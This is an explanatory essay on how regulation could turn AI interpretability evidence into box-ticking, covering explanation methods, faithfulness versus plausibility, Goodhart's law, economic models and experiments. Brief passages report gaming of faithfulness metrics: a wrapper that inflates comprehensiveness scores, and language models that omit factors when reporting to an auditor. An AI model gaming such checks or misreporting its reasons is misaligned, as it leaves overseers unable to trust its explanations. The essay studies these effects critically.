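# How Regulation Could Turn AI Interpretability Evidence into Box-Ticking

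## Interpretability evidence and what happens when it becomes a target

Interpretability evidence is any measurement, explanation or report offered to show why an AI system behaves as it does or how it works inside. It matters because engineers train a modern AI system on examples instead of writing out its rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network, and people can't tell just by reading those numbers why the system produced a particular output. A bank, hospital or AI company that has to answer for that output must find the reasons another way.

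Regulators have good reasons to want explanations of AI models. A United States lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reports that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models behind critical activities. But requiring evidence also gives firms an incentive to produce it, and a firm can get better at producing it without learning much about its model. The firm could then have a complete file of approved explanations and still have little idea how the model will treat an unusual applicant.

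### Two families of evidence

Most explanations that regulators have seen so far are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method explains the model's output after the fact without simplifying the model itself.

SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, uses a rule from game theory to divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. Suppose a lender's model gives a typical applicant a score of 60 and an applicant with a low income and heavy debts a score of 30. Replacing the typical income with this applicant's lowers the score from 60 to 50. Replacing only the debts lowers it to 45, and replacing both lowers it to 30. So income lowers the score by 10 points if it is replaced first and by 15 if it is replaced after the debts, an average of 12.5. Debt lowers it by 15 or 20, an average of 17.5. These averages are the two inputs' shares, and they add up to the full 30-point drop. With more inputs,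 SHAP averages over every possible order, or estimates that average when there are too many orders to try.

LIME, the other well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation, and they hold only for applicants similar to this one. A counterfactual explanation instead states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

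Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out a network's internal computations from its internal activity, meaning the numbers the network computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers to detect some property, such as whether the sentence being processed is in the past tense. If the probe is nearly always right, the activity contains that information, though the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into many separate features, which people or other models then label by looking at the text that activates each one. A feature that responds to fake invoices and to news about embezzlement might be labeled "fraud".

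Activation patching intervenes directly in a model's computation. Researchers might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then on the same sentence about the Colosseum, and copy one component's activity from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, that component carries some information about the landmark's location.

Regulators have much more experience with post-hoc methods than with mechanistic ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals in their main text and leave mechanistic and probing techniques to a footnote. Nearly everything known about how firms respond to explanation rules therefore concerns post-hoc methods.

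### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model should be both faithful and plausible. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two.

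An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation. For example, a text generator can learn from explanations people have written and then explain another model's decisions. It will write what people tend to write when they justify such decisions, but nothing ties its explanations to the computation they are supposed to describe. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

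They also use a thought experiment to argue against judging explanations by whether they help people do their jobs, which sounds like a tough test. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

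The problem remains even when we look inside the network. Natural language autoencoders turn a model's internal activity into a written description, then try to rebuild the activity from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. Conversely, a description could work as a private code, good enough to rebuild the activity but unreadable to any human.

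A regulator can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it. User studies can give a more careful answer. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) recommends them for assessing plausibility but rules them out for assessing faithfulness. Reading doesn't help with faithfulness either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

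Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the thing they care about. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers assess faithfulness through several proxies, each with its own assumptions. A common one, comprehensiveness, measures how much confidence the model loses when someone deletes the words that the explanation marked as important. In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), a model is 70% confident that a short film review is positive. Without the highlighted words its confidence is 40%, so the explanation scores 0.3. A related measure, sufficiency, checks how much of its confidence the model keeps when only the highlighted words remain.

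These measures can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and a model needs only one of them to call the review positive. Highlighting only "superb" scores perfectly on sufficiency but zero on comprehensiveness, because "brilliant" is still enough for a positive result after "superb" is deleted. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error when an explanation's importance weights are used to predict how the model's output will change as the inputs change. A firm that is allowed to choose its own measure therefore has some control over how well its explanations score.

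Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can narrow the choice of faithfulness measure, so they do not conclude that faithfulness is meaningless. Their test case is adverse action notices, because both the rules and their purpose require the stated reasons to be the real ones. In the meantime, a regulator can use a deletion test to expose a bad explanation, though passing the test does not certify that an explanation is good. A regulator can also use a null baseline, which runs an interpretability method on a random or scrambled model, where there is nothing learned to find. If the explanations look just as good there, they were never evidence of what the real model had learned. But such checks require access to the model, skilled staff and a decision about which test to believe, none of which is needed to read a report.

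### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a problem Charles Goodhart encountered as an economist at the Bank of England. In 1970 he and his colleagues found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people in Britain wanted to hold and a few other quantities, including interest rates. The Bank took this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates could apparently replace them, and the controls ended in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation no longer held for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Banks were now free to compete and offered much better rates on deposits, and some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

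In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) claims only that the change of regime explains much of the breakdown in statistical relations involving money, which critics blamed on lax monetary policy. He was intrigued that such relations became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always affected whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He joked in a footnote for a 1975 conference that whenever a government relies on a statistical regularity for control purposes, "that regularity will collapse".

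The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). This is a darker version of Goodhart's law because the damage extends beyond the number to the activity it is meant to measure.

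Most people know Goodhart's law in a third form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence about the auditing of British universities, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). In *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska trace the idea to an earlier writer, Hoskin, and retell a Soviet cartoon about a nail factory that met its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. This is gaming rather than fraud because the nail is real and no rule forbids it.

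"Ceases" is probably too strong, because in Goodhart's own British data the relation for narrow money stayed stable through the same turbulent years. It is safer to say that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, all of which can affect an explanation score.

Suppose a developer tries fifty explanation methods and reports the one with the highest comprehensiveness score. The score is part faithfulness and part noise, so the top method is probably good, but noise probably raised its score too. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and can be written M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G the goal. If noise and faithfulness vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an explanation that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points more faithful than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019)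 compares the effect to drafting basketball players on height alone. It considers this the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount high scores accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric escapes it. Both seem right, because the discount corrects the average but doesn't show which of the high scorers got lucky.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where its old link to the goal no longer holds. Deleting a word or two from a film review leaves more or less ordinary English. But if a developer tunes a method to produce the largest possible drop in confidence, it may leave fragments unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may then fall because the text is strange, regardless of how much the deleted words mattered to its prediction.

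In causal Goodhart, a measure is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers of the same quality. The same could happen with explanations. Developers who understand their models may well write fuller reports, but if a rule requires forty pages, every developer will submit forty pages, whether or not they understand their models.

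Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that detects when a film review's highlighted words have been removed and then reports zero confidence. In their example, the score rises from 0.3 to its maximum of 0.7, while the verdict on the original review and the highlighted words stay the same. An auditor's choice of what to check can also create an opening for manipulation. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers language models that tell an auditor which factors drove an answer, when the auditor can check only some of those factors. If the report determines what the auditor checks, a model can gain by leaving a factor out.

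Only this last mechanism requires someone to work against the regulator. An honest developer who picks the best-scoring method will still run into regressional Goodhart, and penalties for deception won't prevent that.

### Three separate claims

Goodhart's law is too vague to test when applied to rules about interpretability, so it helps to split the worry into three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

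One risk is that developers optimize for plausible explanations. If an explanation counts towards approval, the developer has a reason to choose, tune and word it for the person judging it, who mostly sees whether it is plausible. This can happen without anyone lying, since organizations often settle into symbolic compliance, adopting visible procedures that signal obedience to a law without achieving its purpose. For language models that explain themselves, the bias may exist even without regulation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models already favors plausible explanations over faithful ones. However, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers also use explanation tools to debug their own models, and a plausible but false explanation hinders that work. This risk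 is most worrying where an explanation has no use except to satisfy an outsider.

Another concern is that firms may keep using the explanation methods that regulators and auditors come to expect, even after better ones exist. Banks already work under model risk management, the rules and practices by which they validate, document and monitor the models they rely on. Replacing a familiar method means more validation, more documents and a harder conversation with the supervisor, so firms could stay with older methods even if everyone acts in good faith. There are early signs that a standard set of methods is forming. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite international guidance for insurance supervisors that names Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) and LIME as tools that could accompany complex AI systems. That guidance is far from a mandate, since it also acknowledges the tools' limits and suggests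 simpler models as an alternative. A fixed set of methods would also have a benefit, because a firm that must use the same method as its competitors cannot choose the one that makes its model look best.

The remaining claim is that researchers who might have studied models spend their time documenting them instead, so less effort goes into understanding them faithfully. This is Campbell's second kind of damage. In *The Tyranny of Transparency*, Strathern (2000) retells a case from British local government, where the official indicator of help with elderly people's meals was the number of home helps. Some of those people might have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but a council could raise its recognized performance only by supplying more home helps.

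A rule could well increase the effort that goes into understanding models rather than divert it. A participant from a financial institution at the workshop that Bhatt and colleagues ran said that data scientists will focus on explainability only "when they have to". That is one person's remark, but if it holds widely, there was little effort for a rule to divert. Settling this would require records of how staff spent their time before and after a rule came in.

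All three claims are forecasts. Nobody has yet observed any of these effects under a law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and such laws are too new to have left much of a record. The evidence is therefore indirect. Economic theory can be used to predict what a self-interested firm would do under stated assumptions. Experiments can show that a score could be gamed, but not that a company has gamed it. Tests of mechanistic methods help show whether looking inside the network closes the gap between faithful and plausible explanations or only makes it harder to detect. Lending, banking, hiring and medicine provide the only long record of how organizations behave under actual rules, though mostly with simpler models than the ones now in question. Frontier developers' existing publications about their models give some idea of which evidence they choose to produce and how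 much of it an outsider could check.

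## Economic and mathematical models of firms that must explain their algorithms

### Picking the best of twenty explanations

Even an honest developer can get an inflated score through regressional Goodhart if it tries several explanations and submits the one that scores highest. How misleading that score is depends on why the scores differ.

Let an explanation's score M equal its faithfulness F plus an error E that has nothing to do with faithfulness. Measure all three from their averages, so that a typical explanation scores 0, and suppose that F and E follow bell curves. The faithfulness to expect from an explanation with score M is then

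expected F = M × var(F) / (var(F) + var(E))

Here var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from faithfulness.

Suppose the developer generates 20 explanations, and both variances are 1. The highest-scoring one will score about 2.64 on average, and half of that, 1.32, is faithfulness. This is decent, since an explanation picked at random would average 0, and a developer who could see faithfulness directly and picked the most faithful of the 20 would average only 1.87.

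The developer may also work on presentation, such as the wording and the choice of charts. This polish probably raises some scores more than others, which increases the error variance. If it raised all 20 scores equally, the same explanation would still score highest. If the error variance rises to 9, the best score more than doubles, to about 5.91, but that explanation's faithfulness falls by more than half, to 0.59, because faithfulness now accounts for only a tenth of the variance in scores. A regulator who still assumed that half of any score was faithfulness would estimate it at 2.95, five times its actual value.

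Even then, choosing by score beats choosing at random. This assumes that error is unrelated to faithfulness, which could easily be false. Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode. A faithful explanation must include this, and it will look worse to a regulator than one about income and debts. Faithfulness and error are then negatively correlated. If faithfulness has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 9, any correlation below −1/3 makes the top-scoring explanation less faithful, on average, than a random one. At a correlation of −0.5, its faithfulness averages about −0.35.

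Luck can also come from the data a regulator uses to test a model. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that samples of evidence differ, so a model that fails on one may well pass on another. A developer with unlimited attempts could keep trying until it got a favorable sample. The paper proves that a workable rule exists if the non-compliant distributions of evidence form a credal set. This requires any mixture of two non-compliant distributions to be non-compliant too, since otherwise the mixture could be indistinguishable from compliant evidence.

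### Rewarding only what can be measured

Besides affecting which of its existing explanations a developer chooses, a rule may change what the developer's staff work on. The standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which opens with a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of whatever was on the test. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students test answers to improve her own performance rating.

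In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and a principal who can't see the effort pays according to noisy measurements of the results. The paper doesn't discuss AI, but a regulator can easily replace the principal and a developer the agent. Let t₁ be the developer's effort on evidence that the regulator can measure, and t₂ its effort on understanding its AI model, which the regulator can't measure. The regulator gives the developer a reward worth α for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂.

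A developer maximizing its net payoff adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Let C₁ and C₂ be the cost of one more unit of effort on evidence (t₁) and understanding (t₂), minus any benefit the developer gets from the work itself. The developer chooses its effort so that C₁ = α and C₂ = 0. If the regulator raises α, the developer puts more effort into evidence. To keep C₂ at zero, it must then change t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for each unit it adds to t₁, where C₁₂ and C₂₂ are the increases in C₂ from one more unit of t₁ and t₂. C₂₂ is positive because understanding gets more expensive as the developer does more of it. If the two tasks compete for the same people, C₁₂ is also positive, so effort on understanding falls.

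For example, suppose each unit of understanding is worth 6 to the developer because it leads to fewer bugs. Suppose also that one more unit of either task costs as much as the effort already going into that task plus half the effort going into the other. With a reward of 6, the developer puts 4 units into each task, because one more unit of either would then cost 4 + 2 = 6, the same amount it would bring in.

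| Reward per unit of evidence | Effort on evidence | Effort on understanding | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The developer works twice as hard at the highest reward as at the lowest, so anyone who looked only at its spending on interpretability would think the rule had worked.

Holmström and Milgrom also study an extreme case where the agent finds an hour on one task exactly as burdensome as an hour on the other. A builder renovating a house can finish on time, which the owner can measure, or be careful and helpful, which the owner can't. Builders will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and don't mind how they divide it, so the owner can ask for care. But any bonus for speed, however small, gives the builder a reason to put every hour into speed. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract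 therefore has no bonus.

Some evidence suggests that real contracts follow this logic. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which could either employ their own salespeople or use independent agents. The best predictor of a company employing its own salespeople was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. Because this research is about how firms write contracts, it is only indirect evidence on whether rewards divert effort.

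The argument depends heavily on the sign of C₁₂. If work on evidence makes understanding easier, C₁₂ is negative and the conclusion reverses. If the "plus half" in the example were "minus half", a reward of 6 would raise understanding from 8 units to 12. C₁₂ could well be negative, since some developers already use explanation tools to debug their models. The sign probably depends on how easily a developer can get a good score without understanding anything. Work on evidence helps understanding if a good score takes real insight, but gets in its way if polish is enough.

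A law also differs from a wage because it usually sets a pass mark instead of paying by the unit. In the example, a rule that required 4 units of evidence and rewarded nothing beyond that would lower understanding from 6 to 4, but no further. A regulator that ranked developers against each other would give them a reason to keep producing more evidence, even as understanding fell further.

Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to design jobs differently. They show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first worker don't distract the second. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes firms that rely heavily on tools other than pay. An AI developer could give compliance work to a separate team instead of its researchers, but this would help only if that team had its own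 budget and didn't keep taking the researchers' time.

### When a firm prefers to stay opaque

Some firms may not want to produce evidence at all. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm might do something harmful on its own, as when a pricing algorithm learns to collude with a competitor's. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, x, and how likely it is that the algorithm does no harm, p. It tries to minimize

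C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × fine

C(x) is the cost of moving explainability away from its starting level, x₀, the level the firm would choose without regulation. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of finding and fixing problems to reach compliance level p, and it is lower when the algorithm is easier to understand. The rest is the expected fine. The firm pays a fine only if the algorithm misbehaves (probability 1 − p), the regulator audits it (probability m) and the audit catches the problem (probability η(x)). A more explainable algorithm may be easier to audit, so η can rise with x.

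The regulator chooses how often to audit, and tries to minimize

(1 − m × η(x)) × (1 − p) × K + γ(m)

K is the harm to society if nobody catches the misconduct, and γ(m) is the cost of auditing. The regulator adds audits until the cost of one more equals the harm it would prevent.

Explainability therefore makes the firm's own checks cheaper, but it also makes the regulator's audits riskier for the firm. The firm invests in explainability if the savings outweigh the added risk, and obfuscates if they don't. Obfuscating here means making the algorithm harder to understand than it would have been with no regulation.

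Lambin and Raizonville use simple cost formulas, under which the firm invests only if η³ × K × fine is greater than 4η′, where η′ is how much an extra unit of explainability improves an audit's chance of success. They illustrate the model with K = 1 and a fine of 4, which reduces the condition to η³ > η′. The table below applies this condition to a strong and a weak auditor, with the remaining constant in the cost formula set to 1.

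| | Strong auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an audit catches misconduct, at the starting level (η) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gain in that chance per unit of explainability (η′) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| η³ | 0.512 | 0.064 |
| Firm's choice | Invests | Obfuscates |
| Compliance if explainability could not change | 56% | 24% |
| Compliance after the firm's choice | 62% | 19% |

Halving the auditor's skill reverses the firm's choice. A firm that expects competent audits has to understand its own algorithm to avoid misconduct, but it has little reason to look for problems if it expects weak audits. Explainability then mainly helps the auditor. In the extreme case where an auditor can't detect anything in an ordinary algorithm, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

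A larger fine can make up for a weak auditor in this version of the model, but the fine in the example would have to more than triple, to above 12.5. A large enough fine can favor openness because concealment makes it harder for the firm to check its own algorithm. Lambin and Raizonville cite earlier models of law enforcement in which concealment only helps offenders avoid detection, and larger penalties can backfire by making them spend more on it.

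In the model, requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are lets the regulator adjust its audits to each firm. An explainable algorithm suggests that the firm is probably compliant, so the regulator can audit it less, which rewards openness. But audits of explainable algorithms are also more likely to succeed, which tempts the regulator to audit them more. Lambin and Raizonville call this temptation "regulatory opportunism". It tends to outweigh the reward for openness when fines are small and explainability helps the auditor a lot but the firm only a little. With the numbers in the table, disclosure would push each firm further in the direction it was already going, making the firm facing the strong auditor more open and the firm facing the weak one more opaque.

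Lambin and Raizonville suggest that legislators could remove this temptation by giving the regulator a goal that doesn't depend on how easily an audit succeeds. Where audits backfire, they would consider leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability. They admit that a minimum standard requires defining and measuring explainability precisely, and any measure brings back the problem of the best of 20 explanations. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), keeps the warning that audits may lead to more black-box algorithms.

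In the model, the variable x is real explainability, meaning how far people can identify misconduct by the algorithm. The firm can make its algorithm clearer or murkier, but it can't make a murky algorithm look clear. If it could, disclosure would work worse than the model implies, because a firm could get the reward for openness without becoming easier to audit.

The model also puts the burden of proof on the regulator, who can fine the firm only after proving misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville note that requiring firms to prove their innocence would strongly increase their incentive to be explainable, although they don't model this. That seems right as long as explanations are hard to fake. A firm that must prove its algorithm is safe has no reason to be opaque, but it has a strong incentive to produce a convincing explanation. Shifting the burden could therefore solve the problem of concealment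 while making plausible but unfaithful explanations a worse problem.

### Full explanations and price competition

An explanation rule could hurt people even if every explanation were honest. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms, such as lenders, that compete on price, quality and explanations. Each customer gets a benefit from a lender's quality and then loses the price and a further amount,

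t × (1 − ξ) × distance

The distance is how far the lender's way of explaining decisions is from the one that would suit the customer. One applicant might want to know what would have changed the decision, while another might want to know how each part of the application counted. ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and t is how much customers mind a poor fit.

Partial explanations suit some customers better than others, so if the two lenders use different explanation methods, each keeps some customers even when the other is slightly cheaper. When the lenders are otherwise alike, each can charge t × (1 − ξ), where ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and t is the price with no explanation. Half explanation therefore halves the price. If customers have a right to a full explanation, they understand both lenders perfectly, nothing distinguishes the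 lenders, and competition drives the price to zero. Neither lender can then recover what it spent on quality, so both leave the market.

This happens only when customers care enough about explanations, or quality costs enough, that βt is above 4/9, where β is the cost of quality. Below that threshold, requiring full explanations is the best policy. If both lenders use the same method of explanation, the limit on how much explanation the rule can require is tighter. With βt = 1, for example, the market has no stable outcome once the required level passes 4/9. This matters for the idea of a standard toolkit, because rules that push every firm towards one method would remove one way firms can differ.

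The paper's title overstates its results. Mohammadi and colleagues find that requiring explanations generally leaves society at least as well off as making them optional, provided the regulator chooses the level sensibly. The harm comes from requiring full explanations everywhere. In the published version (2025), where the policymaker considers only consumers' gains, flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

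The result also relies on assumptions that leave out box-ticking: explanations cost nothing to provide, they never reduce accuracy, and customers always value more explanation. Real lenders also differ in many other ways, including branches, reputation and speed, so full explanations would probably not drive prices close to zero. A more believable finding is that, without any regulator or auditor involved, firms with different methods hold back part of the explanation to avoid a price war, even though giving it is free.

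### A simple explanation must be wrong somewhere

Both economic models of explainability assume that a firm could fully explain its algorithm if it wanted to. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that this is often impossible for a complex AI model. He treats an explanation as a simpler function meant to reproduce the model's outputs. He measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

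Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different answer on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would be a program that computes the model and is much shorter than the shortest program that can do so, which is impossible. A simple explanation's worst error is therefore at least as large as the smallest possible change in output. If a model only approves or refuses loans, such an explanation gives the wrong answer for at least one possible applicant.

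This result is weaker than it sounds, because one wrong answer in a billion would satisfy it. Rao's results about the number of inputs matter more in practice. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1, the model's output never changes faster than its inputs do, and an explanation may be off by at most 0.1. One way to explain the model is to divide the possible inputs into small boxes and list one answer for each box. For two inputs, 64 boxes are enough, but ten inputs take about 1.1 trillion. Rao also states a lower bound for all such smooth models, but it can only hold for the hardest ones, because a model that gives everyone the same score is also smooth and takes one line to explain.

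Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. This is fair if the error must be negligible for every possible input. A regulator can avoid the conflict by accepting a known rate of error or by asking only about a particular case. Rao shows that an explanation covering a limited range of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate, so a lender can't cite the theorem as a reason not to explain a single refusal.

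The limit does matter for gaming. If a rule demands an explanation of the whole model that is both short and exact, an honest developer may have no way to comply. And if a simple explanation must be wrong somewhere, the firm may be able to choose where the errors fall. Suppose a lender's explanation matches its model for 99% of applicants, and the other 1% are recent immigrants whom the model treats differently. The explanation would still score very well on any measure of average accuracy.

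Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study what a regulator should ask for when it can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. Many explanation tools are designed to lose as little information as possible overall. The paper shows that such tools are generally inefficient for regulation because they describe the model's average behavior. It also shows that requiring lenders to use models simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient, as long as the lender's interests aren't too far from the regulator's and the best model is complex enough. In tests on consumer lending, complex models with explanation tools designed for the specific context did better than simple transparent models, for both the lender and the regulator.

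### What the models would need

None of these models includes a firm that can fake its explanations and also has to prove its own case, the situation most relevant to box-ticking. Holmström and Milgrom come closest, in a footnote about agents who manipulate the measure itself. If manipulation wastes resources, they say, the best reward balances that waste against the real work the reward encourages. This suggests weaker rewards for scores that are easier to manipulate, but they don't say how much weaker.

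The models also offer little insight into whether firms would keep using outdated methods, because the available methods stay fixed in all of them. A model of that problem would need to include the cost of switching and how regulators learn about new methods.

A model can prove that certain assumptions are enough to produce an outcome. This is most useful when the outcome is surprising, and few people would guess that audits could make firms' algorithms harder to understand. But a proof can't show how often the assumptions hold, and these models' conclusions depend on quantities they take as given. Lambin and Raizonville's argument would mostly favor audits if η were 0.8 in practice, but it would be a reason to worry if η were 0.4.

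Some of these quantities can be measured. A regulator could roughly estimate η and η′ by planting known faults in algorithms and counting how often auditors find them with and without good explanations. The error in an explanation score is the easiest to study, because researchers can build a model whose workings they know, explain it with the usual methods and compare the scores with the truth.

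## Experiments on explanation scores and on the choice among explanations

### Higher scores for the same explanations

A developer can raise an explanation's faithfulness scores enormously without changing the explanation or the model's answers. Hsia and colleagues showed this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures that delete words and track the model's confidence. If the model starts with confidence c in its answer, then

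comprehensiveness = c − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence with only the highlighted words − c

Higher scores are better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Confidence ranges from 0 to 1, so if a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, no explanation can score above 0.7 on comprehensiveness or 0.3 on sufficiency. The two scores can add up to at most 1 for any text.

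They trained language models on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They then highlighted a tenth of the words in each text using LIME, attention, integrated gradients and, as a control, random selection. Attention uses the weights that the model gives to words as it processes the text. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the text changes from blank to complete. They then put each model inside their wrapper, which detects missing words, and measured comprehensiveness again.

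| Highlighting method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The models gave the same predictions on ordinary text as before, and the highlighted words didn't change. Random highlights scored 0.65 after the change, while the best real method had scored 0.38 before it. A regulator who compared two developers by this score could therefore prefer the one whose explanations were unrelated to its model.

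Sufficiency rose much less, by 0.05 on average for film reviews and 0.20 for BoolQ, mainly because it had less room to rise. The film-review model was already 85.8% confident when it was given only the highlighted words. It was still 77.7% confident without them, so pushing that figure towards zero could raise comprehensiveness a lot.

All this is possible because both scores depend on how the model treats cut-up text. Such text is easy to tell apart from ordinary text, and users don't submit film reviews with a tenth of the words missing, so a developer can change how the model treats it without any user noticing. Yet the scores are used as evidence about the model's behavior on ordinary text.

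Other faithfulness tests have similar weaknesses. One test for language models that explain their own answers inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention that word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score by answering at random and repeating the whole input as its explanation. For image classifiers, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong explanation method called Fake-CAM that can beat leading methods on existing measures.

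### When explanation methods disagree

Even a developer who would never tamper with a model has to choose an explanation method, and the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them thought that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They worried more about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the decision. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

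Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagreed. One of their models predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven facts about each person. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the inputs that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. When the methods ranked the top 11 words in news articles, most pairs put the same word in a given position less than 10% of the time. This is a strict test, since two methods could choose the same 11 words in a different order and score zero. On images, however, LIME and a common version of SHAP shared about 95% of their most important regions.

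The methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a simple formula trained on the same data. If this holds generally, they agree least on complex models, which most need explaining.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves near one applicant, while SHAP compares that applicant with others. A data scientist debugging a model can learn from both. A regulator who receives only one explanation may never find out that another method would have given a different one.

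In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for data in tables (23%). When two explanations disagreed, participants chose the SHAP version in two-thirds of the cases where it was an option. They chose the least popular method only 7% of the time.

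Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements between explanations in their own work, seven settled them with a personal rule of thumb, five were unsure how to, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The first two groups make up the 86% that the paper reports as either using ad hoc rules or not knowing how to settle disagreements. The sample is too small to estimate how common each habit is, but it shows that some practitioners have no principled way to choose.

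These habits matter for regulation even though no regulator took part in the study. Anyone who picks the explanation that fits their intuition is selecting for plausibility. If many people use SHAP because it is the usual choice, a standard toolkit can start to form before any rule requires one.

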